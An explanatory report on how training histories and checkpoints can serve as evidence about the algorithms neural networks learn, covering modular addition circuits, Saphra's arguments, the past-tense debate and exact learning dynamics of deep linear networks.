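# Inferring what a neural network has learned from how it learned it

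## What is a learned solution, and what can be observed while it forms?

A neural network is a computer program whose output depends on a large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights. Designers decide how the weights combine, and a training procedure sets their values by repeatedly correcting the network against examples. The finished network may translate French or add integers in ways its designers cannot explain. To find out how it works, a researcher can examine its internal parts, or she can go back over its training to see what it learned first, which errors appeared and disappeared, and when those parts formed. The study of this history is called training dynamics or learning dynamics. The question here is how far the history is evidence about the finished network.

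### How a network learns

Training uses a measure of error called the loss, a single number that gets smaller as the network's answers improve. Calculus gives the slope of the loss for each weight, which is how fast the loss would change if that weight alone changed slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with a new batch of examples. In symbols, the new weights are θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the old weights, ∇L(θ) is the slopes and η sets the step size.

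The initial weights are random, which is why the loss starts high, and so is the order of the training examples. A random number generator produces both, so its starting number, the random seed, determines both. To find out how much this randomness matters, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (*PolyPythias*, 2025) assembled ten training runs for each of five sizes of language model, varying only the seed within each size. A checkpoint is a copy of all the weights at one step of a training run. Anyone who has it can run the network as it was at that step, test it, examine its internals, or resume training from there.

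This report discusses language models more than any other kind of network. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a confident wrong guess produces a high loss. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer holds a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each token position in the text and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Attention heads carry information between positions. Each head compares the current position with earlier ones, converts the strengths of the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted average of information from those positions to the current position's vector. The other main parts, multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), transform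 each position's vector separately.

Heads and MLPs add to the vector rather than overwriting it, so the vector at any layer equals the original input plus the sum of all contributions so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). This lets a researcher remove one head's contribution from the sum, a method called ablation, and see what happens to the answer.

### Behaviour, representation and algorithm

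Here, a learned solution means the way a network computes its answers, rather than the answers themselves. The statement that a network "can add" may concern its behaviour, its representations or its algorithm. Its behaviour is the answers it gives, which we can observe for only a finite number of inputs. Its representations are the patterns of internal activity that encode the input, such as the number 8. Its algorithm is the series of operations that turns those patterns into an answer. This division draws heavily on the work of the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished what a neural system computes, the algorithm and representations it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the computation. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends his scheme for artificial networks.

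Addition on a clock face illustrates the difference. Ten o'clock plus three hours is one o'clock. This is called addition modulo 12, because the count starts again at 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on the same task with 59 numbers instead of 12, and described two ways the networks compute the sum. Both start by representing the numbers as equally spaced points on a circle. On a twelve-hour dial, 10 would be at 300 degrees and 3 at 90.

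In the procedure called the Clock, the network adds the angles of the two numbers. For 10 and 3, 300 plus 90 is 390 degrees, a full turn plus 30 degrees, which is the position of 1. This requires multiplying coordinates of the two points with each other, which attention makes possible. In the Pizza procedure, the network takes the midpoint between the two numbers, inside the circle, and the answer depends on which line through the centre is closest to that midpoint. The midpoints of 10 and 3, 0 and 1, and 5 and 8 all lie on the line at 15 degrees, which stands for the answer 1. This procedure needs only an average and an absolute value, which an MLP can easily compute.

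For inputs a and b, the Clock gives a candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. The Pizza multiplies this score by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. The extra factor does not depend on c, so it scales every candidate's score equally, and the same candidate scores highest unless the factor is zero. On a twelve-hour dial, it is zero for opposite pairs such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, whose midpoints all fall on the centre although their sums differ. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, and the networks combine several circles with different spacings, so the weakness hardly shows in overall accuracy. When Zhong and colleagues cut a Pizza network down to a single circle, however, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and to zero at particular differences between a and b. The accuracy of a Clock network cut down in the same way did not depend on the difference.

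The two networks thus seemed to give the same answers and contain the same circles but use different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues dispute this in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025). They downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained and examined whole groups of neurons at once, in the layer just after attention. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points filled the same flat disc, the shape that midpoints make. They argue that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) had already given one description of both algorithms. Each group of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and together the groups identify one of them, much as a number can be identified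 from its remainders on division by several divisors. *a geometric calculator*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a language model that adds in a related way. For 6 + 8, the model computes the sum modulo 2, 5 and 10 on separate circles, getting 0, 4 and 4, and does the same for other moduli on further circles.

The original measurements still stand. In the Pizza network, small changes to the first number had almost the same effect on the scores as small changes to the second (99.37% similarity), while in the Clock network the effects were much less similar (33.36%). Whether this difference makes them two algorithms or two versions of one depends on how finely one describes an algorithm, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that neural networks blur the line between an algorithm and its implementation. A claim that two networks have "the same solution"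 is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a level of description.

Knowing how a network represents its inputs is not enough to tell which algorithm it uses. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a helix. It also proposes that they add by moving along the helix in the manner of the Clock, but this claim needs its own tests. Identifying the algorithm is useful because it helps predict how a model will handle inputs that nobody has tried. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses Llama-3.1-8B, a language model in which researchers found one addition circuit used for both plain sums and questions such as which month comes six months after August. As long as that circuit remains in use and controls the output, it gives a stronger reason to expect right answers to new questions of either sort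 than a good score on old questions does.

### What training leaves on record

The loss at each training step is the easiest record to collect, but also the hardest to interpret. ICLR Blogposts' *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* points out that a language model's loss goes up when the model is trained on a batch of gibberish, and that it can also go up when the model acquires a fundamental ability. A smooth curve can be misleading too, since many small, abrupt gains at different times can add up to a steady decline in loss.

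Researchers learn more by splitting the score by skill or by single item. The survey by Barez and colleagues cites a study that tracked a separate learning curve for each of one million tokens across five training runs. The choice of score also matters, because a rule that counts only exactly right answers can make accuracy jump while the probability of the right answer rises gradually.

Two checkpoints with equal accuracy may also make different errors. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each checkpoint's answers to multiple-choice questions with those of the final checkpoint, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement reached about 0.5 by step 1,000, stayed there until about step 10,000, and then rose until the end, so individual answers kept changing for most of the run. The type of error can reveal more than the number of errors. For example, a network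 that fails on nearly opposite pairs is probably working with midpoints, which can't be inferred from its accuracy alone.

Researchers can also measure the network's internals. The most common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to recover some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from the network's internal activity. When van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for seven linguistic properties, most of the gain in what the probes could recover came between steps 1,000 and 10,000. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. The pattern that encodes a property can also shift between checkpoints, so a probe trained at one checkpoint does worse at another. A progress measure is a more specific tool, a number computed from the internals that tracks one mechanism while it forms. But researchers usually have to work out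 the finished mechanism before they can define such a measure, so they tend to need much of the knowledge that an outsider would hope to gain from it.

Besides observing training, researchers can use checkpoints to intervene in it. Ablating a head at step 5,000 and again at the end shows whether the network depended on it at each point. Researchers can also resume training from a checkpoint with one thing changed, which can establish a cause in a way that a learning curve alone cannot. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) repeated the last 7% and the last 21% of its language models' training with most pronouns switched to the feminine, and measured gender bias fell on the targeted benchmark.

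### Public checkpoints

Training a language model is expensive, so most of this work depends on training histories that others have saved and published. *Amuro and Char* (2024) found that only a small subset of large language models came with public intermediate checkpoints. Researchers have most heavily used Pythia, a suite that Biderman and colleagues built for such research. It has 16 models in eight sizes, with each size trained once on a large English text collection and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed. Every model has 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one at every thousandth step up to 143,000.

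| Suite | Size in parameters (weights) | Checkpoints | Particular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | 154 per model | Same text in the same order at every size |
| PolyPythias | 14 to 410 million | 154 per run | Ten random seeds per size |
| GPT-2 retraining runs (2021) | 124 and 355 million | 600 per run | Ten runs in all, at close spacing |
| OLMo (2024) | 1 and 7 billion | More than 500 | Tools to inspect the text seen at each step |
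| Olmo 3 (2025) | 7 and 32 billion | From every stage of training | Later stages, including reinforcement learning |

Such a suite lets several teams examine the same training history and check each other's findings. They can hold the text constant and vary the model size, or look up what text a model was trained on just before it changed. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) follows the attention heads of a 14-million-parameter Pythia model through all 154 checkpoints, with nine more seeds available to test whether the result was specific to one run. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares nine models from the Pythia, OLMo and LLM360 families, which were trained on different text.

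The spacing of checkpoints limits what researchers can observe during training. A thousand Pythia steps cover about 2.1 billion tokens. Induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in the models where researchers first described them. If they form in the same window in Pythia, only one saved checkpoint, at step 2,000, falls inside it. Many studies use even fewer checkpoints to save computing time. A change may therefore look sudden only because nobody saved or examined the steps in between.

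The OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, raise a different difficulty. *OLMo* (2024) describes checkpoints from ordinary pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of text. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released checkpoints from several stages of training: pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, 100 billion more tokens of selected material, a stage on long documents, and then training on instructions, preferences and rewards. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) draws on all three stages before instruction training. When a model is trained in stages like these, "the end of training" can mean several different moments, and a circuit in use at one may not be in use at the next.

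### Two aims

Barez and colleagues distinguish two reasons for studying training. The first is to explain how and why a mechanism forms, changes, settles or disappears. The second is to use that development to find out which parts of the network carry out a computation, decide between rival explanations of how the network works, or predict what it will be able to do later. This report covers the second reason, using development as evidence about the network.

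In a finished Pizza network, Zhong and colleagues found three main circles and three extra ones that contributed almost nothing. The main circles alone gave 99.7% accuracy, and the extra ones alone gave 16.7%. They conjecture, but did not check against the training record, that the extra circles formed early to handle the nearly opposite pairs that the main circles got wrong, and that weight decay, a constant pressure towards small weights, later took away their role. This is an attractive explanation of why the extra circles exist, and it fits Naomi Saphra's view that one can fully understand a network's internals only in light of their development. But if the conjecture is right, someone who had watched the extra circles appear just as the errors on nearly opposite pairs went away would naturally have inferred, wrongly, that the finished network relies on them.

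## Why should the course of training say anything about the finished network?

In her essay *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra argues for studying how models train. She uses the title for research that examines only the finished model and explains each part by the purpose it seems to serve. She compares such explanations to the story of how the leopard got his spots. Biologists can use evolution to explain a trait in ways other than its present usefulness, and she applies four of these kinds of explanation to neural networks.

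A part of a network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, because it did a job early in training that it no longer does. It may be a side effect that never did a job, which is how Saphra thinks of junk DNA. It may exist only because something else formed before it, as a complex eye could develop only after simple light sensing. Or it may be weak because a competing part took over its job, as animals with a keen sense of smell often rely less on their eyes. Saphra expects vestigial parts to be common because networks change so much during training. Early on, language models behave much like tables of short word sequences, and they follow grammatical patterns only later. Her standard example of a vestigial part is the neuron in an image classifier that responds to a single class of picture, such as cats.

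Saphra doubts that ablation can settle what a part of a network does. Removing a part creates internal activity unlike any the rest of the network received during training, and the network may break down for that reason alone. She returned to the point in an interview with Quanta Magazine, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025). If switching off a neuron ruins a model's French, the neuron may have been producing French, or it may interact strongly with many other parts. This is a good reason to want a second kind of evidence, but it does not make training history better evidence than ablation, because a record of how a part formed does not directly show whether the network still uses it.

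Saphra writes that "Causal claims require interventions!" and concedes that claims based on watching training may need experiments too. She also accepts that some claims need no history at all, for example that a particular neuron becomes active when a certain property is present. In practice, she asks only that researchers repeat their analysis of the final checkpoint on several earlier ones and check whether their explanation still makes sense.

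Saphra and five co-authors make a more ambitious argument in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan et al., 2026). They describe models as snapshots of processes that unfold over time, and say that a science of AI must explain why training produces the behaviour it does. They would measure progress by three abilities: predicting a property of a model from its training set-up, redirecting a run that is going wrong, and designing a procedure that reliably produces a chosen property. They grant that someone could have these abilities without any understanding, for instance by fitting a curve to past runs. They also grant that engineering without much theory has worked very well so far, though they think its gains are fragile.

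Most of that programme concerns why a model came to behave as it does, but one of their examples is directly about how the finished model works. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into many features, and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most, are popular tools for interpreting trained networks. Both also give plausible-looking results on networks whose weights are still random. Researchers needed only the checkpoint from before training to discover this. A plausible result on a trained network is therefore poor evidence, by itself, that the tool has found something the network learned.

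### The syntax example

Saphra's main example concerns grammar. In "My uncle drove me to a football match", the words "football" and "match" form a unit, which sits inside a larger unit, and so on up to the whole sentence. Linguists draw this nesting as a tree. Some researchers have claimed that in trained language models, words close together on the tree have similar representations, and they take this as a sign that the models process sentences hierarchically. Saphra points out that words close together on the tree also tend to occur together often. For example, "football" appears with "match" more often than with "uncle", so a network that only tracked which words occur together might show the same pattern.

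The final checkpoint fits both explanations, so she turns to the training history to choose between them. She writes that models mostly encode local information early in training, then learn long-distance dependencies more easily when they can stack them onto short, familiar phrases. She concludes that we can be more confident that some language models are hierarchical.

The observation that local patterns are learned first is weaker evidence than the claim about familiar phrases. A network that merely tracked which words go together would probably also learn local patterns first, because they are more frequent and more regular. Saphra and Lopez (2020) make this point in *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up*, noting that "the" comes before a noun all the time, while "either" followed some words later by "or" is much rarer. The claim about familiar phrases rests on an experiment they designed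 to test it.

The experiment used LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of it. The training text was a million tokens of random symbols, with 1,000 planted instances of a rule that imitated "either" and "or". Under this rule, a special opening symbol, then a short phrase, led to a special closing symbol. The phrases came from a list of 100. In one version of the text, each phrase also appeared 1,000 times outside the rule, so the network could learn it separately. In the other, the phrases appeared only inside the rule.

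The network took less time to learn to predict the closing symbol when it had already learned the phrases. It may have built the long dependency on top of a short one, but Saphra and Lopez saw a more mundane possible explanation. During training, the correction for a wrong guess at the closing symbol has to travel back through the phrase to reach the opening symbol. An unfamiliar phrase produces large errors of its own, which can overwhelm that correction. The rule would then take longer to learn even if the network built nothing on the phrases.

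To separate the two explanations, they looked inside the networks. They estimated how much of the network's internal state came from the opening symbol (h_A), from the phrase (h_B) and from the two together (h_AB), and computed

‖h_AB − (h_A + h_B)‖ / ‖h_AB‖

where the bars stand for the length of a vector. The result is zero if the two contributions simply add up, and it grows as the effect of one comes to depend on the other. It was much higher in the network that knew the phrases, and it rose throughout training. That network had tied the opening symbol to the phrase, as one would expect if it was using the phrase as a building block.

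The network trained on familiar phrases learned faster, but it learned a less general rule. When Saphra and Lopez tested it with random phrases between the opening and closing symbols, it failed to predict the closing symbol. The network trained on unfamiliar phrases had learned to predict the closing symbol from the opening one, almost regardless of what came between them. Someone who heard only that the first network "learned hierarchically" would probably have guessed that its rule was the more general one. Saphra and Lopez also warn that memorised strings of random symbols may not behave like the predictable phrases of a real language.

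Other experiments show that this example doesn't generalize to every network. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) describes models that could solve grammatical tasks using either the tree structure or a shortcut based on the most recent noun or auxiliary verb. Training on text with many clauses embedded in the middle of other clauses led models to adopt the structural rule, while training on simpler sentences led them to adopt the shortcut. Networks also don't always learn local patterns first. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models*, trained transformers on an artificial grammar and found that they learned the most abstract, global regularities first and the more local ones later. These models applied patterns too widely early on, and further training corrected this.

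### How much an observation is worth

Probability theory gives a precise form to the difference between the two observations in the syntax example. Call the two candidate solutions A and B, and the observation O. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, can be written as

P(A given O) / P(B given O) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(O given A) / P(O given B)]

The first ratio on the right is how much more likely A seemed than B before the observation. The second, the likelihood ratio, is how much more likely the observation is if A is the true solution than if B is, and it is the only one of the two that depends on the observation.

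Suppose a researcher thinks two explanations, A and B, are equally likely, and that one of them must be right. She then observes something that A would produce with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.6. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.5, and the probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If B would have produced the observation with probability only 0.1, the ratio is 9 and the probability of A rises to 0.9. The observation fits A equally well in both cases, but it supports A more strongly in the second because it fits B less well. A researcher who has only checked whether the training history fits her favourite explanation therefore doesn't yet know how strongly it supports that explanation.

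The numbers here are invented, but they show how strong each piece of evidence in the syntax example is. A network is likely to learn local patterns first if it is hierarchical, and fairly likely to if it only tracks co-occurrence, so seeing this barely changes the odds that it is hierarchical. The speed-up from familiar phrases looked like stronger evidence until Saphra and Lopez noticed that drowned-out corrections would produce it too. Their internal measurement was valuable because drowned-out corrections gave no obvious reason to expect the opening symbol and the phrase to become so entangled.

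The formula also helps us avoid some easy mistakes. If A seemed improbable to begin with, at 0.2, even a ratio of 9 raises it only to about 0.69. We can multiply the ratios from two observations only if, once we know the solution, neither observation makes the other more or less likely. Finding local patterns at step 1,000 and again at step 2,000 of the same run is close to a single observation. The formula also compares only the solutions on the list, so if the network uses some third method, choosing A or B will be wrong even when the calculated probability is high.

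Nobody knows these probabilities for a large language model. Estimating them would require either a theory of how each solution develops or a set of networks whose solutions researchers have identified by other means. Without either, the researcher has to judge how a network with the rival solution would have learned, and the inference is no more reliable than that judgement.

For the course of training to count as evidence about the finished network, three things have to be true:

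1. The order of learning depends on the solution. If the training data or the schedule fixed the order whatever happened inside the network, the order would carry no information about the inside.
2. The rival solutions under consideration lead to different orders. Learning may depend on the solution in general while two particular solutions still pass through the same stages.
3. What formed during training is still in use at the end. The extra circles in the Pizza network, which contributed almost nothing to its final answers, show why this needs checking.

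The first two premises determine the likelihood ratio. The third is separate, because a researcher may correctly identify what a network was doing at step 5,000 and still be wrong about what it does at the end of training.

### Ruling a solution out

If an observation is nearly impossible under one candidate explanation, any explanation that could account for it becomes more likely relative to that one, and the researcher doesn't need careful estimates for the others. *[ASoT] Policy Trajectory Visualization*, a short forum post written during a training programme for AI safety researchers in the winter of 2022, contains an argument of this kind about a network that steers a mouse through a maze.

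The post's author drew an arrow at each position in the maze to show the mouse's average move, weighting each direction by the probability the network gave it, and watched the arrows change over training. The network learned to avoid different walls at different times. The author concluded from this that the mouse sees more than its immediate surroundings, and acknowledged that this was already known, because the network receives a picture of the whole maze. The example is a useful exercise because we can check the reasoning against a known answer.

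Suppose the network chose each move using only the few squares around the mouse. Two places with the same surroundings would then give it the same input. The weights are fixed at any one checkpoint, so the same input would produce the same probabilities. As soon as the network learned to avoid a wall in one place, it would also avoid the matching wall in the other. If it avoided only one of them, it must be using some information from further away.

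But perhaps the mouse met some walls more often than others. It always starts in the bottom-left corner, according to *Understanding and controlling a maze solving policy*, so it may well have had more practice with the walls near there. This makes no difference for two places with identical surroundings, because a network with only a local view cannot tell them apart and learns the same thing from practice at either. But the extra practice could be the whole explanation when the surroundings differ. Even a mouse with a very short view receives different inputs at a wall beside a long corridor and a wall at the end of a dead end, and the network could learn the more common one first.

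The argument therefore works only for walls with matching surroundings, and the post does not report comparing such walls. It cites one area at the bottom right of the maze and another at the middle left. The observation counts against a single wall-avoiding rule that the network learned all at once and applied everywhere, but it does not exclude a collection of local responses learned one by one. Anyone with the checkpoints could make the missing comparison by finding two places with identical surroundings and comparing the arrows there throughout training.

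Even then, we would mostly learn what the network does not do. It might plan a route, head in a general direction, or have learned separate habits for separate regions of the maze. All of these use information from beyond the nearest squares, and when the network learned to avoid walls does not obviously favour any of them.

### An older dispute: "went", "goed", "went"

Decades before anyone published training checkpoints, psychologists argued over the same kind of inference about children, based on errors that appeared and later disappeared.

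Young children learning English first use a few past tenses, such as "came" and "went". Most are of very common irregular verbs, and children tend to get them right. Later they start to make errors such as "comed" and "goed", including on verbs they used to get right. The correct forms eventually return, so a graph of their accuracy on irregular verbs is U-shaped. In the middle stage, children can also form the past tense of a verb they have never heard. A child told that a man knows how to "rick" will say that he "ricked" yesterday. Many researchers concluded that the child had moved from memorising words to applying a rule. The errors were the strongest evidence for this, since children don't learn "goed" by copying adults.

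The inference works only if a mind without such a rule would be unlikely to make these errors. In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), Rumelhart and McClelland set out to show that such a mind might well make them. They built a small network that took in the sounds of a verb's root and produced the sounds of its past tense. A single layer of adjustable connections linked 460 input units to 460 output units, and each unit stood for a combination of sound features. Nothing in the network corresponded to a rule such as "add -ed".

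The researchers first trained the network on the ten most common verbs, eight of them irregular, for ten passes. They then added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and trained it on all 420 for another 190 passes. By the end of the first phase, the network did well on the common irregular verbs. Its performance on them fell after the new verbs were added, and from about the 11th to the 30th pass it favoured regularised past-tense forms such as "gived" over the correct ones. Its performance then recovered.

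The dip occurred because hundreds of regular verbs strengthened the connections leading to the "-ed" ending. Verbs with similar sounds share connections, so for a while the regular pattern overwhelmed what the network had learned about "give" and "come". Repeated training on each irregular verb eventually corrected this. A network could therefore show a dip and recovery without an explicit rule, so that sequence alone looked like much weaker evidence for one.

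Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), replied that the training schedule had produced the dip. Performance began to fall exactly when Rumelhart and McClelland changed the list, which raised the share of regular verbs from 20% to 80%. Pinker and Prince argued that the same network could produce almost any curve if the mixture were changed in other ways. Rumelhart and McClelland had acknowledged that their schedule exaggerated the change a child goes through, but defended it by arguing that a child's vocabulary grows explosively at some point and that the new verbs are mostly regular.

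Pinker and Prince checked this against records of children's speech. The share of regular verbs in the children's vocabularies stayed close to 50% at every stage, with no rise before the errors began. The problem was clearer with plurals. Very few English nouns have irregular plurals, even among the most common ones, so a child never goes through a period when irregular plurals dominate. Yet one child, Adam, said "feet" nine times before he first said "foots", more than a year later.

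Rumelhart and McClelland had shown that a network without an explicit rule can produce the U-shaped curve under some schedule. Given this objection, their result weakens the inference about children only if such a network is reasonably likely to produce the curve from the language that children actually learn from. Pinker and Prince gave good reasons to doubt that Rumelhart and McClelland's network would. But their own explanations of the dip did not all depend on a late-developing rule. They suggested that the ability to apply rules might mature later than memory, or that children might not realise at first that "go" and "went" are forms of the same verb, and so have no pairs from which to learn any pattern. They thought the second explanation more likely.

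In *From rote learning to system building*, Plunkett and Marchman later removed the sudden jump from the schedule. They trained a network with an extra layer of units on a gradually growing set of verbs, to see whether a single mechanism could pass from memorised forms to systematic ones without an abrupt change in its input. Dips also occur outside the 1986 schedule. *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese* (2024) reports 705 checkpoints from models trained from scratch on Chinese text. On many grammatical phenomena, accuracy fell slightly after the models had seen somewhat more than 100 million tokens, then rose again.

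McClelland and Patterson looked for a feature of the curve on which the two sides disagreed, and proposed suddenness. They reasoned that a child who discovers a rule should begin to apply it all at once, whereas a network should change gradually, as children do. This is the right kind of comparison, but it works only against theories in which rules arrive suddenly. Pinker and Prince had already described a theory in which a child considers many candidate rules, which gain strength as examples accumulate and compete to produce the past tense. A child who learned this way could also improve gradually.

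Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it unclear who had won the past-tense dispute, and much better networks have not settled it. In *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, Kirov and Cotterell (2018) returned to the past tense with the kind of network then used for machine translation. They argued that it overcame most of Pinker and Prince's criticisms of the 1986 model. The dispute was partly about whether regular and irregular verbs take one internal route or two. Kirov and Cotterell made no claim about which was true of their own network, because they could not tell from its behaviour what happened inside.

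## When does theory tie the order of learning to internal structure?

Researchers can calculate how deep linear networks develop during training, whereas the two sides of the past-tense dispute had to guess how a learner with the rival solution would develop. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) gives equations for the whole course of training in these networks. The equations connect the order of learning to the number of layers.

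In a linear network, each unit outputs a weighted sum of the units in the previous layer, without transforming it further. Extra layers therefore don't expand what the network can compute. If W₁ and W₂ are the weights of two successive layers, a single layer with weights W₂W₁ gives the same outputs. After training, networks with one and two layers of weights can thus agree on every input, but they learn differently.

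### How a single pattern grows

Suppose a network receives the word "canary", "salmon", "oak" or "rose", and must output 1 for each property that living thing has and 0 for each it lacks. All four grow. The canary and the salmon move, while the oak and the rose have roots. Only the canary flies, only the salmon swims, only the oak has bark and only the rose has petals. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) used a very similar example to model how children learn about living things.

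Singular value decomposition splits this table of items and properties into independent patterns, or singular modes. Each mode links a pattern across the items to a pattern across the properties, and its singular value, s, measures the strength of the link. One mode treats all four items alike and captures what is true of them on average (s = 2.65). Another separates animals from plants (s = 1.73). A third separates the canary from the salmon, and a fourth separates the oak from the rose (s = 1 for each). Adding up the four modes, each multiplied by its singular value, gives back the original table. The broader modes are stronger here because they involve more items and properties.

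At any moment of training, the network has its own strength for each mode, a, which starts near zero and should end at s. In a network with two layers of weights, the mode's signal passes through one weight, p, on its way into the hidden layer (the layer between input and output) and another, q, on its way out, so a = pq. The squared error on this mode is proportional to (s − pq)². Gradient descent in very small steps then changes the two weights at the rates

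τ dp/dt = q(s − pq)  and  τ dq/dt = p(s − pq)

where t is training time and τ is a constant that is larger when the steps are smaller. By the product rule of calculus, τ da/dt = (p² + q²)(s − a). If the two weights start equal they stay equal, so p² + q² is just 2a, and

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

Each weight's correction contains the other weight as a factor, so while both are tiny, neither can grow quickly. Growth speeds up as they get larger and levels off as a approaches s, which makes the learning curve S-shaped. Solving the equation gives the time at which a mode that starts at a₀ reaches half its target:

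t = (τ/2s) ln[(s − a₀)/a₀].

With τ = 1 and a₀ = 0.001, a mode with s = 4 gets there at about 1.04 and a mode with s = 1 at about 3.45.

In a network with one layer of weights, a weight's growth doesn't depend on the size of a weight in another layer. Each mode follows τ da/dt = s − a, and every mode that starts near zero reaches half its final value at about 0.69τ, whatever its strength s. For D layers of weights that all start equal, Saxe and colleagues obtained τ da/dt = D a^(2 − 2/D) (s − a), which also gives the learning times for three layers.

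| Layers of weights | Mode with s = 4 half learned | Mode with s = 1 half learned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 3.45 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 2.37 | 9.14 | 3.9 |

All three networks end with a = s for both modes, so their final outputs are the same. The learning times depend on the step size, but their ratios don't. If the assumptions behind the equations hold, a two-layer network that starts from small weights must learn the strong mode long before the weak one, while a one-layer network cannot. The timing therefore gives a very high likelihood ratio between the two. The example proves that the timing of learning can carry information about a network's internal structure that its final outputs lack, although anyone with access to this network could count its layers instead.

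### Broad categories before fine ones

In the example with four living things, the two-layer network is halfway to learning the general mode at t = 1.49, animals versus plants at 2.15, and canary versus salmon at 3.45. For a while, it has learned that a salmon is an animal but has hardly begun to distinguish it from a canary. It therefore gives some weight to the prediction that a salmon flies, even though nothing in the data supports this. At full strength, the general and animal modes each contribute 0.25 to that prediction and the canary–salmon mode contributes −0.5, so the three cancel. But the network learns the canary–salmon mode last, so the prediction climbs to about 0.38 at t = 2.6 before it falls back to zero.

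Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to those of children who believe that worms have bones. The errors also bear on the past-tense dispute, in which Pinker and Prince objected that Rumelhart and McClelland had produced their dip by changing the list of verbs. Here an error appears and disappears without any change in the training data, and no rule is involved. In a one-layer network, by contrast, all the modes grow in step, so the predicted chance that a salmon flies never rises. The proof does not cover Rumelhart and McClelland's network, which also had only one layer of adjustable connections, because its verbs shared sounds.

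The equations also give each item's position in the hidden layer. Item i has one coordinate for each mode, equal to √a times the item's value in that mode's pattern. At t = 2.6, the squared distance between canary and salmon is 0.31, against 1.58 between canary and oak. At the end of training, these squared distances are 2 and 2.73. The network therefore separates animals from plants first and individual animals later. Saxe and colleagues compare this result with an earlier simulation of a nonlinear network, whose hidden layer also separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual species.

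They also describe a way to detect this geometry from behaviour. If you teach the network a new fact about one item, such as "a canary has property x", by adjusting only the weights from the hidden layer to the new property, it will attribute x to other items in proportion to how much their hidden activity overlaps with the canary's. A salmon would get x with strength 0.86 at t = 2.6 but only 0.37 at the end of training, and an oak would go from 0.28 to 0.14. Similarly, young children extend a new fact to distantly related things, and older children extend it more narrowly.

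These results describe how the items are arranged relative to each other, not what any single hidden unit does. Rotating the whole arrangement changes every unit's activity but preserves the distances between items, and adjusting the outgoing weights to match keeps the network's outputs the same. So seeing a network learn to separate animals from plants first is no reason to expect an "animal neuron". Even the distances follow from the equations only if the starting weights are small, because networks that start from large weights can compute the same function with the items arranged differently.

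The order also isn't evidence that the fine distinctions depend on the broad ones, because the modes do not interact in these equations. If we deleted the animal–plant mode from the data, the network would learn to tell canaries from salmon at exactly the same time as before. The broad distinction comes first only because its singular value is higher, and a researcher could calculate that value from the training data without observing the network. Saxe and colleagues also constructed data in which groups within a broad category are so unlike each other that a finer distinction has the highest singular value, so a network trained on such data would learn the finer distinction first.

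### What the assumptions are doing

The derivation assumed that the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally, that the starting weights are small and balanced between layers, and that the network is linear. The result depends on each assumption, and removing just the first invalidates the simplest version of the inference.

Suppose one input pattern varies more than another, perhaps because it appears more often in the data. If λ is its variance, the one-layer equation becomes τ da/dt = s − λa, and the mode is half learned at about 0.69/λ. Modes with variances of 4 and 1 now reach that point at 0.17 and 0.69. A one-layer network can therefore learn in a definite order too, so we can no longer infer depth from the order alone. The shape of the learning curve still helps, because a one-layer network improves fastest at the start, while a two-layer network with small initial weights makes almost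 no progress at first.

The two-layer equation becomes τ da/dt = 2a(s − λa) if the directions in which the inputs vary match the input patterns of the modes. Saxe and colleagues found that this condition held approximately for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. When the condition fails, the modes interact and we can no longer follow each with its own equation.

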